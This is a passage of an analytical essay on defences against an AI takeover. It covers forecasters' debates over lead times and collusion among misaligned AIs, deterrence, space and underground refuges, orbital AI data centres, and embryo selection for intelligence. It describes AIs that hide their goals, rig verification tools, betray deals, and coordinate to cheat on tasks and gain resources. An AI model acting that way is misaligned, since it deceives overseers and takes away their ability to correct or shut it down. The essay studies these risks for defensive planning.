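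Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, partly sided with Davidson. He argued that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences built, they would have as much influence over their AI as the government and all of civil society, acting together, would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that this would differ from his scenario, provided the staff also distrusted the AI. In his scenario, the company's leaders trust it and worry about China. Davidson's check is therefore most useful to people who already suspect their AI, and Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort.

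### How much does a six-month lead matter?

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully and was close enough behind the leader. He fears that six months would be too far behind, because the leader could think of a strategy the rival had missed or sabotage the rival's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that.

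Davidson answers that a six-month lag seems tolerable because rolling out new physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover. Whether he is right depends on how fast physical production grows. A rival six months behind the leader has 71% as many robots if the leader's stock doubles every year, but only about 1.6% as many if it doubles every month.

The lag could be much worse in research. If AI research ran at ten times its ordinary speed, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. Davidson's argument is strongest for equipment such as air filters, because each building has to be fitted with them only once and the defender does not have to match the attacker's factories.

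### Is one leading AI safer than several?

Davidson took slow deployment as a reason not to merge all AGI work into a single project. Buterin goes further, and thinks defence is hopeless precisely when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues against "Plan C", which Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race to a lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, and use the time to make one AI safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, sees little practical difference between this and an open race for dominance, since everyone in such a race believes they are the good side. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would spread defensive AI widely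 and physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no organisation held the complete set.

Alexander, whom Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the better side should then surrender, any more than Ukraine should lay down its arms because war is evil. Pace instead compares joining the race to a country building enough nuclear weapons to end humanity in order to stop a rival from doing so first, and thinks people should condemn both countries. The comparison with Ukraine works only if the careful company's AI would probably be aligned, because otherwise that company is building the same danger as its rivals.

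Having more companies also helps less than it seems to. If five leading developers each have a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 83%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 30%. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied to Buterin, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods on similar data, so the probability may be closer to 30%. Five companies with different approaches to alignment would help much more than five that copied each other.

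Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned. He prefers international control of AGI development, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence. But he disagrees with Buterin's preference for defences that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves". Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is similar. In his view, it may be tolerable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must be aligned.

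The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants something similar. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he hopes monitoring would keep aligned AIs ahead and misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But he thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he knows of no good way to impose one.

### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

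If several superintelligences exist and none is aligned, Finnveden expects they could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by betraying the others. An AI that would get a third of everything from a three-way split might instead help people defeat the other two in return for 80%.

Davidson thinks people would have advantages in making such deals. They need only one AI to inform on the rest. They can also make promises through courts and contracts, whereas AIs that plan to lie and break the law have less reason to believe each other. Revolutionary groups often turn on their own members after they win. People might also not have to offer much, because an AI that gained little from each extra unit of resources could settle for far less than 80%.

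Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. They could ask it for tools to check that it would keep its word, but it could rig the tools. Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others.

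Events in 2026 make cooperation between AIs more plausible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that got loose within OpenAI and coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, all without courts or contracts. But they came from one company, so their behaviour is weaker evidence that rival companies' AIs would trust each other.

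### When would the risk of failure deter an AI?

Suppose an AI values complete control at 1, defeat at 0 and not attacking at s, which is somewhere in between. An attack with probability q of success is worth q on average, so the AI attacks only if q is greater than s. An AI that already runs much of the economy might put s at 0.9, and defences that cut its chance of success from 99% to 80% would then deter it. The same defences might not deter an AI that expects people to discover its goals and replace it, because it could put s as low as 0.3. Deterrence may also only delay an attack, because q can rise as the AI gains more robots and influence.

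This calculation counts a partly failed attack as a defeat for the AI, and Kokotajlo disputes that. He says that even if a superintelligence couldn't hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by both the United States and China. The AI loses little by failing to kill survivors who can't hit back.

Finnveden considered whether the American military could divide its forces among AIs from different companies. Kokotajlo expects it wouldn't, because doing so would slow the race with China and the government would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were safe. He grants that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, more like a war than a single clean strike. Buterin's deterrent is therefore much more plausible in 2027, while people can still shut the AI down, than in 2030, when it has an army.

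*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, also treats attribution, or establishing who was behind an attack, as a deterrent. A state may hold back if it expects retaliation. Attribution could also deter a hidden AI that people could still switch off, but it would do little to deter one that already controlled the army.

### Attacks that nobody prepared for

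Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could describe in advance. Buterin examines disease, hacking and persuasion and finds that none guarantees the AI victory, but the AI could use a method that isn't on his list. After the December news about cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering, some of which will look obvious in hindsight.

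This is a good argument against expecting any set of defences to guarantee survival. It is a weaker argument against the claim that defences reduce the risk, because some of them work even if nobody predicted the attack. A mechanical filter, for example, catches particles whatever genes they carry. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI could sell filters that stopped every virus except its own. That would be difficult with mechanical filters, because people can test them with harmless particles of the same size. It would be easier with vaccines, or with sensors designed to recognise particular molecules. Viliam also imagined the AI keeping a list of people with filters and shooting them. It could, but it would then need weapons near all of them as well as a virus, which would make the plan slower to prepare and easier to notice.

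Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time. By 2025 there were reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk those users out of them. He says societies don't react as they should even after a first disaster. Covid did not lead to a ban on laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to massive investment in defences.

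He is right about what usually happens, but the American stockpile of smallpox vaccine and the post-quantum encryption standards are exceptions. In both cases officials knew exactly what they were preparing for, which they would not with Demski's unknown attack.

### Which defences survive which assumptions?

The disagreement is about four questions: how fast AI will progress, how many developers will stay near the front, whether any strong AI will be aligned, and whether people will install the defences beforehand. Some defences work only if the answers to all four are favourable, while others only need to be installed in time.

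| Defence | If AI progress is very fast | If one developer is far ahead | If no strong AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and filters already in place | Still work | Still work | Still work |
| Software already proved correct | Still works, but covers few systems | Still works within its specification | Still works if people wrote and checked the specification |
| Sequencing to detect new diseases | Works only where laboratories already exist | Works if others run the laboratories | Works if people can do the analysis without AI |
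| New vaccines and drugs | Testing and production may take too long | The leader decides what to develop | AI could sabotage the research |
| Analysers against persuasion | Soon fall behind the persuader | Nobody else can build a good enough one | Nobody can trust them |
| Defences against drones | Factories may not be ready | The leader has the larger army | The defending drones may join the attack |

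Passive equipment made before AGI holds up best because it doesn't depend on an AI's honesty. People can design, test and distribute a respirator themselves, and a hostile AI can't manipulate the device itself, though it could still persuade the wearer to take it off or a government to throw the stockpile away. Filters also need replacing, so homes and hospitals would need spares that didn't come from a factory the AI controlled. Active defences could achieve far more, but only if the AI that builds or runs them is trustworthy.

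Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a five-page version of *AI 2027* in which the defences hold. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with the timing, because nobody could build tools to resist a superintelligent persuader until 2028, when Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. This is a serious problem for the analysers, but not for masks, which factories were making long before 2025. Kokotajlo agrees that later AGI would leave more time to develop and deploy defences.

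### The case for resilience without superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend resilience for different reasons in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. Making one company's model safe would not protect people from other models, so they want many kinds of defence, including alignment. They call resilience the most neglected kind and want it to become central.

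They also think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. As evidence that AI still struggles with open-ended work, they report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers by leading AI agents. If they are right about slow organisations, people would have more time to prepare than in *AI 2027*. But slow change would also delay the defences, because a hospital that takes years to adopt an AI system may take years to adopt respirators too.

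Narayanan and Kapoor don't show, or try to show, that resilience would stop a superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which they first set out their view, rejects the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. Someone who agrees with them would build defences mainly against human misuse of AI and against accidents. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo would want many of the same defences, but would insist that people be able to run them without AI.

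The two views lead to different conclusions about medical testing. Kapoor and colleagues observe that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, may limit how fast AI can cure diseases, and ask what prevents computer simulations from doing some of the testing. Faster testing would help a lot in a pandemic. But if a misaligned AI had designed both the vaccine and the simulation, the slow trial in human volunteers might be the only check it couldn't rig.

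## Would settlements in space survive an AI catastrophe on Earth?

People living on another planet might survive even if every defence on Earth failed. Elon Musk has made this one of the purposes of his rocket company, SpaceX. In its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company argues that leaving Earth would give humanity "species-level redundancy" and spare people the fate of the dinosaurs.

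Unlike an asteroid that hits Earth, an AI might follow people to Mars. In 2012, Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that Mars would be an escape from dangers on Earth, according to a New York Times account that Gizmodo retells. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't come too. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind.

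Dwarkesh Patel raised the same problem with Musk in *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Grok, the AI that Musk's company makes, would be on the ship with the settlers, so Patel asked why a hostile Grok wouldn't arrive with them. "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about," Musk answered. He wants intelligence to survive, preferably with humans included, and expects nearly all of it to be AI in the long run. Patel asked whether the AIs on Mars were meant to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk agreed, then added that he was "very pro-human". A settlement meant to carry on even with only its AIs is not insurance against AI for anyone who cares mainly about people.

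### Which disasters would reach both planets?

A settlement on another planet would help only against disasters that stay on Earth. The philosopher Ian Stoner thinks few important disasters would, because people would take war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb replies in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily mean one on Mars.

Suppose each of two planets has a 10% chance of losing its whole population in a given century. If the disasters are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of losing both populations is 1%. If the disasters are perfectly correlated, so that whatever kills one population always kills the other, the chance of losing both is still 10%.

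Humanity faces some of each. Take Toby Ord's 10% risk from misaligned AI this century, treat all of it as extinction, and add, for illustration, a 6% risk per planet from disasters that stay put. People confined to Earth would have a 15.4% chance of dying out:

1 − (0.90 × 0.94) = 0.154

With a self-sufficient Mars, and an AI that always reaches both planets, the chance would be 10.3%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06² = 0.103

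The settlement removes almost all of the 6% and none of the 10%.

Natural disasters are the clearest example of dangers that would strike Earth and a space settlement independently, but they are also the smallest part of the risk. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* estimates that the natural risk of human extinction is probably not much above one in a million per year, or 1 in 10,000 per century, since the average mammal species lasts about a million years. Most of the benefit of a second planet would therefore have to come from surviving things that people make, such as engineered diseases. The six-month voyage to Mars would act as a quarantine against these diseases, though not against an infection that stays hidden for years.

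### Would an AI follow people to Mars?

Ord thinks they probably would not. In his book *The Precipice*, he calls the risk from misaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets. Matthew Rendall disputes this in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). Rendall mainly argues against the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks settling space is unlikely to make extinction rare enough to secure a very long future. Thorstad's argument leaves out AI, so Rendall addresses Ord's claim separately.

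Rendall argues that an AI on Earth could transmit a copy of itself to Mars in minutes, but the copy could do nothing unless somebody there loaded and ran it. Some groups would settle space to get away from Earth, whether for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and they might refuse all contact. A few might build their own superintelligence to help block the signals, and others might give up modern technology. Rendall admits that these controls would sometimes fail, but with enough settlements, only a minority would have to keep the AI out.

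A commenter called titotal replied that the AI wouldn't need a receiver, since it could send a machine to kill the settlers, which is much easier than sending people. Ships can leave for Mars only when the planets line up, every 26 months, and the trip takes about six months by the ordinary route. A settlement could therefore have only about 32 months to prepare if the AI took over just after a launch window closed, and as little as six months if it took over while a window was open.

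Everyone in a space settlement would depend on walls that hold in the air. This fragility weakens Rendall's view that distance favours the defender, who can watch the attacker coming. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Zach Weinersmith, who has researched a book on settling space, gives the rule of thumb that an object moving at three kilometres a second carries as much energy as its own weight in TNT. The energy grows with the square of the speed, so a 100-tonne cargo ship that hit a settlement at six kilometres a second would release the energy of 400 tonnes of TNT, even without a warhead.

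The AI might not bother to attack a settlement in space. Rendall says it would need strange motives to hunt down a few isolated people on another planet. Titotal answers that the same reasoning should protect the isolated Sentinelese islanders on Earth. If an AI would kill them because it wanted every available resource, it would eventually want Mars too. I find titotal more convincing, although an AI with all of Earth to build on might leave Mars alone for a long time.

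A settlement can't be both harmless to an AI on Earth and able to defend itself. If it could build a rival superintelligence, the AI would have a reason to attack early. If it gave up advanced technology, it would be no threat, but Kai Williams, another commenter, points out that people probably can't live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. Rendall concedes that a settlement in pre-modern conditions could not defend itself.

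Having more settlements raises the chance that at least one survives only if their fates are independent. Rendall imagines ten settlements. If each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But if the survival of all ten depended on whether the AI cared enough to look for them, the chance would stay at 5%.

### What would a settlement need?

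A settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth to have any chance against a hostile AI, which could otherwise destroy it by stopping shipments. Arepo, who also replied to Rendall, argues that a partly dependent settlement could still be valuable if it outlasted a disaster and then sent people home. That works for a nuclear winter or a pandemic, which eventually ends, but an AI that had taken over Earth would still be there when the settlers returned.

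The settlers would also have to refuse software from Earth, including updates for the machines that keep them alive, and write their own. They would need telescopes to spot approaching craft and a way to stop them. They would also have to trust the computers they had brought. In the first decades nearly every chip and robot on Mars would come from Earth, so an AI that was already hiding its goals could arrive with them before anyone knew there was a reason to break contact.

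A settlement's best protection would be an aligned AI about as capable as the AI attacking it. But people who knew how to build one could also build it on Earth, so a settlement with its own aligned AI would matter mainly if a careless developer on Earth had ignored a known way to align AI.

### How long until a settlement could live without Earth?

Weinersmith estimates that a Mars settlement would need about a million people, and possibly far more, to survive the loss of Earth. Industry is a bigger obstacle than inbreeding, since a few thousand people can't make their own medicines, chips and spare parts. The lowest estimate he found, from the engineer Casey Handmer, was 100,000 people, and it assumed big advances in AI and robotics. Those advances would make a settlement quicker to build but more exposed, because each person would depend on more machines that an AI could take over.

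Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX granted Musk a billion shares, which he will receive only if a permanent Mars colony has at least a million inhabitants and the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion.

The schedule has slipped. Musk had planned to send five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rockets, to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had turned to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in under ten years. Work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) quotes him as saying that a Mars city would take more than twenty years. He prefers the Moon because ships can leave every ten days and arrive in two days.

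The Moon is a worse refuge because it is so close. An infected passenger could land before showing symptoms, and a hostile AI could reach it in days at almost any time. Gottlieb adds that the Moon has almost no atmosphere and that its day lasts 28 Earth days, with enormous temperature swings.

SpaceX had flown 12 Starship tests by May, and Wall (2026), in *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*, described plans for Starship's first orbital flight, carrying 26 communications satellites. By mid-October it had reached orbit. But Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars. One is refuelling in space, which SpaceX has repeatedly delayed.

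Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, so there are about nine in twenty years. To move a million people in that time, SpaceX would have to send about 110,000 in each window. At 100 people per ship, that is 1,100 ships per window, not counting cargo. SpaceX's Dragon capsule has carried 78 people since 2020. Births on Mars could make up some of the number, but nobody knows whether pregnancy and childhood there would be safe, and finding out would require following children until they grew up.

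Even if Musk's twenty years were right, the chance that AGI had not arrived first would be 67% if AGI had a 2% chance of arriving each year, 12% if that chance were 10%, and practically zero if it were 45%. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Weinersmith for 80,000 Hours, suggested that millions of AI scientists might solve the technical problems much sooner. If they did, the settlement would still arrive after the AI it was supposed to protect people from.

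### Would a refuge on Earth be better?

If Weinersmith had a budget for getting humanity through the next century, he would spend none of it on space. He says people who only want a pocket of humanity to survive should "dig a hole or put a city underwater". Even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars, because it would still have air, water and gravity that suits human bodies.

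A refuge on Earth would cost far less than a settlement on Mars. SpaceX hopes to cut the price of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. If each settler needed ten tonnes of equipment from Earth, a million settlers would need ten million tonnes. At $185 per kilogram, lifting that into orbit would cost $1.85 trillion, not counting the cost of sending it on to Mars. A refuge on Earth for 10,000 people would cost $10 billion, even at a generous $1 million per person. Builders could dig it with machines they already own, so it could be ready in years rather than decades.

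The Oxford Uehiro Centre's essay agrees that refuges on Earth would be cheaper, but is more favorable to settling Mars. Distance slows weapons, diseases and dangerous information, and a refuge in space might help against threats nobody has thought of. Gottlieb thinks the fair comparison is with bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice closer. But few disasters would last that long. Most people in a refuge would need to stay inside only until a disease had died out or the skies had cleared.

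| Disaster on Earth | Settlement on Mars | Settlement on the Moon | Refuge on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid strike | Safe if self-sufficient | Safe if self-sufficient | Probably safe away from the impact |
| Nuclear war | Safe unless the war spreads | Within easier reach of weapons | Safe if nobody targets it |
| Engineered pandemic | Six-month voyage reveals most infections | Two-day voyage reveals few | Safe if sealed in time |
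| Hostile AI | Signal in minutes, craft in months | Signal in about a second, craft in days | Already within reach |

None of the three would be safe in the scenario in the table's last row. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors hiding in bunkers. Even in that scenario, a small refuge on Earth could be kept secret, while a city on Mars would be easy to see. The city would be safer than a refuge on Earth only if the AI confined itself to Earth for a long time, and building one is a lot of money to spend on that one possibility.

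### Asteroids, wars and suffering

Settling space also creates new ways to do harm. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that the ability to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to steer one towards it. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by two centimetres a second, ten years later the asteroid is more than 6,000 kilometres (about the radius of the Earth) from where it would have been. Depending on the direction of the push, that could prevent an impact or cause an asteroid that would have narrowly missed Earth to hit it.

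Deflection technology can at most eliminate the natural risk. If that risk is below one in a million per year, a slightly larger yearly chance of misuse would leave humanity worse off. An AI would have little use for such a slow weapon, which would also wreck its own data centres. The danger comes more from governments or settlements at war. Weinersmith also worries about ordinary spacecraft, because if many countries and companies kept millions of tonnes of hardware in orbit, that hardware would carry a great deal of destructive energy.

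The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres, both critics of space settlement, expect such wars because no common government could keep the peace between distant worlds. Deudney compares a settled solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs", and warns that giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Torres argued in 2018 that settling space could therefore cause enormous suffering. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied the following year that this argument was unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could do harm by delaying settlement.

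Rendall also doubts that the wars would happen, because distance makes attacks difficult and leaves settlements with less to fight about, just as Bolivia and Bhutan have no reason to go to war. Arepo cites an estimate that a laser is effective only within about one light second of a target that can react. That range is slightly less than the distance from Earth to the Moon, and far less than the distance to Mars, which is at least three light minutes. Rendall worries more about suffering without war. Settlers might build dystopias, or spread wild animals to other planets and multiply the animals' suffering.

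More settlements would also mean more places where somebody could build a dangerous AI. Jordan Stone, replying to Rendall, argues that one careless settlement could doom the rest, since nobody could supervise settlements across such distances. If each of ten settlements had a 5% chance of building a hostile AI that could reach the others, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. On Rendall's more hopeful assumption, the chance that at least one of ten settlements would survive is also 40%.

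These arguments mostly apply to future centuries, after people have spread widely through space. The space industry will affect AI much sooner.

### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI chips. The network, called Starmind, is the first the United States has approved for processing data in orbit. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the plan.

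SpaceX's licence requires it to deploy all one million AI satellites by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). If SpaceX starts in 2028, the earliest date in its prospectus, it would have to launch an average of about 230 a day. In March, it had about 9,600 communications satellites in orbit.

Musk wants to put AI computing in orbit because of the electricity available there. A solar panel in orbit produces about five times as much as one on the ground and needs no batteries for the night. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, and that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing every year than the total running on Earth by then. Patel worked out that launching 100 gigawatts of it a year would take about 10,000 Starship launches, more than one an hour. Zvi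 Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, rejects the 36-month forecast outright and says that the shortage of electricity on Earth is a policy choice that governments could reverse.

Even if Musk is far too optimistic, the plan would spill over directly into AI, because every improvement that makes a Mars settlement cheaper also makes it cheaper to put AI chips in orbit. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending on AI was already $7.7 billion, roughly four times its capital spending on space and its Starship development costs combined. The prospectus describes the Moon as both a stepping stone to Mars and a way to add a terawatt of AI computing a year, which is twice the average electricity use of the United States. Musk wants to make satellites on the Moon from lunar silicon and aluminium. A lunar base that could keep running without Earth would be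 a good refuge for people, but an AI could use it too.

AI running in orbit would be harder to shut down in some ways. On Earth, officials can cut a data centre's power or send in the police, but a data centre in orbit would run on sunlight, which they can't cut off. They could jam its links to the ground, though satellites that pass data to one another by laser could route around a blocked station. Shooting down thousands of satellites would fill their orbits with debris, which could stay there for centuries at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres.

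The satellites would be easier to stop over several years. Nobody can repair failed chips in orbit, so the network would shrink unless rockets kept bringing replacements. People who still controlled the launch sites could stop those rockets. That wouldn't help against an AI that needed the satellites for only a few months.

Vitalik Buterin's emergency brake, which would shut down AI chips that don't receive weekly signatures, might work better in orbit than on the ground, because a government could hardly take thousands of satellites apart to remove it. The FCC or Congress would have to require the brake before launch, because nobody could add one to a chip already in orbit.

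## Could human enhancement produce people able to make AI safe in time?

Human enhancement is meant to keep anyone from building a hostile AI, whereas air filters, verified software and refuges would protect people from one that already exists. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, smarter people might solve it or find another way to prevent a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and favour using the time to make people smarter. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has worked out the idea in the most detail and has also written a long case against it.

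The methods closest to working act on embryos, so the people they produce would need twenty years or more to grow up. Treatments for adults would avoid that wait, but nobody yet knows how to make a healthy adult much smarter.

### How much could parents gain by choosing an embryo?

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one of the resulting embryos in the womb. The laboratory can first take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. Parents who choose the embryo with the highest score can expect to gain, compared with a random choice:

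gain = expected maximum of n draws × accuracy of the score × spread among siblings

The first factor is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos typically stands above their average. (A standard deviation measures spread, and for IQ in the whole population it is 15 points.) The factor is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and only 2.51 for a hundred. The accuracy runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

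Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated what a perfect genetic test would achieve. They assumed that genes alone give siblings a spread of 7.5 IQ points, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes as conservative. With ten embryos, the gain is:

1.54 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Nobody had such a test then, and nobody has one now. The highest accuracy so far comes from *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* (2025), which describes a score developed at Herasight, an American company that tests embryos. Its researchers checked the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. They used siblings because a score can seem accurate among strangers merely by identifying children from advantaged families, which is no help in choosing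 between embryos with the same parents. After correcting for errors in the intelligence tests, they put the accuracy among siblings at about 0.45. The total spread of IQ among siblings, including differences that no genetic test could predict, is about 10.6 points, so the gain from ten embryos is:

1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6 ≈ 7.3 points

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect genetic test | Gain with the 2025 score |
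|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |

The true gain may be smaller. The British volunteers took a test of only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. Before correcting for the test's errors, the score's accuracy was 0.355, which would make the gain from ten embryos 5.8 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than performance on a short test, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how unreliable the test is. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* treats about 6 points as an upper bound. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* found that scores for cognitive traits lose more of their accuracy among siblings than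 Herasight's score does. The company also doesn't disclose exactly how it builds its score, so outsiders can't fully check it.

The score is less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, because most people in the genetic databases have European ancestry. It is about 64% as accurate for African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7.3 points to 4.7.

Few couples have ten healthy embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by Gwern, puts the typical number at about five and notes that the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. If each of five embryos had a 50% chance of becoming a baby, the expected gain would fall from 5.5 points to about 3.1.

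Accuracy has still improved a lot. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reported an earlier simulation in which choosing the best of ten embryos gained only about 3 points.

A gain of 7 IQ points would matter to a family but add few exceptional scientists. About 100,000 American babies a year are born through IVF. If their parents were average and all had ten embryos to choose from, about 22 of the 100,000 children would have IQs above 160, instead of about 3. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic enhancement.

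### Selection over several laboratory generations

Biologists hope to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into eggs and sperm. A woman could then have hundreds of embryos to choose from without the painful procedure that doctors now use to collect eggs. Choosing among that many embryos would gain perhaps 12 to 15 points, as the table shows.

The same technique would allow a much more powerful method. Researchers would select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make another set of embryos, and repeat. Only embryos from the last round would become children. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less, so five rounds could fit into two and a half years, whereas five human generations take more than a century.

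In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen estimates that such methods could raise IQ by about 50 points. Laboratory selection might raise an embryo's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains a little over 12% of the differences in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about a third, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If the children's IQs averaged 150 and varied as much as IQs normally do, a quarter would be above 160.

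That calculation extends small effects far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* argues that nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of favourable variants would still add up, without side effects, in a person who has nearly all of them, and that finding out would take decades. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing any trait too far would be dangerous and expects parents to stop at a few standard deviations. But the critic's objection applies there too, since hardly anyone alive is that far from average.

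The main technical obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to reliably give human cells the pattern of chemical marks found on the DNA of natural eggs and sperm. These marks control which genes are active, and an embryo made from cells with the wrong pattern may not develop normally. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first birth from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm was 2033. Gwern thought repeated selection was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades.

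Repeated selection also has a drawback for parents. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would probably need cells from many donors, and the children could be more closely related to one another than to the couples who raised them.

### Editing an embryo's genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so it doesn't require many embryos. It works best for diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Origin Genomics, a New York company founded by Cathy Tie, is testing ways to repair such genes (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

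Intelligence would need far more edits. If each added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and each could damage the DNA somewhere else. Editors also have to know which variants raise intelligence. A polygenic score can work well for choosing an embryo even if it relies on variants that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with ones that do. Editing those variants into an embryo wouldn't raise its intelligence. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly said that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

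### What companies sell and what the law allows

Parents can already buy embryo selection, the weakest of these methods. Nucleus Genomics sells predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence along with tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best and the worst, choosing the best instead of picking at random would gain about half that, or 7 points. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a gain of 3 to 7 points for embryo selection by an earlier company, Heliospect.

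American law does not stop clinics from ranking embryos by predicted IQ. British clinics may test embryos only for serious inherited conditions that the regulator has approved. *Embryo testing* (Ilic, 2026) points out that laboratories can now learn more about an embryo than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line between informing parents and selecting children.

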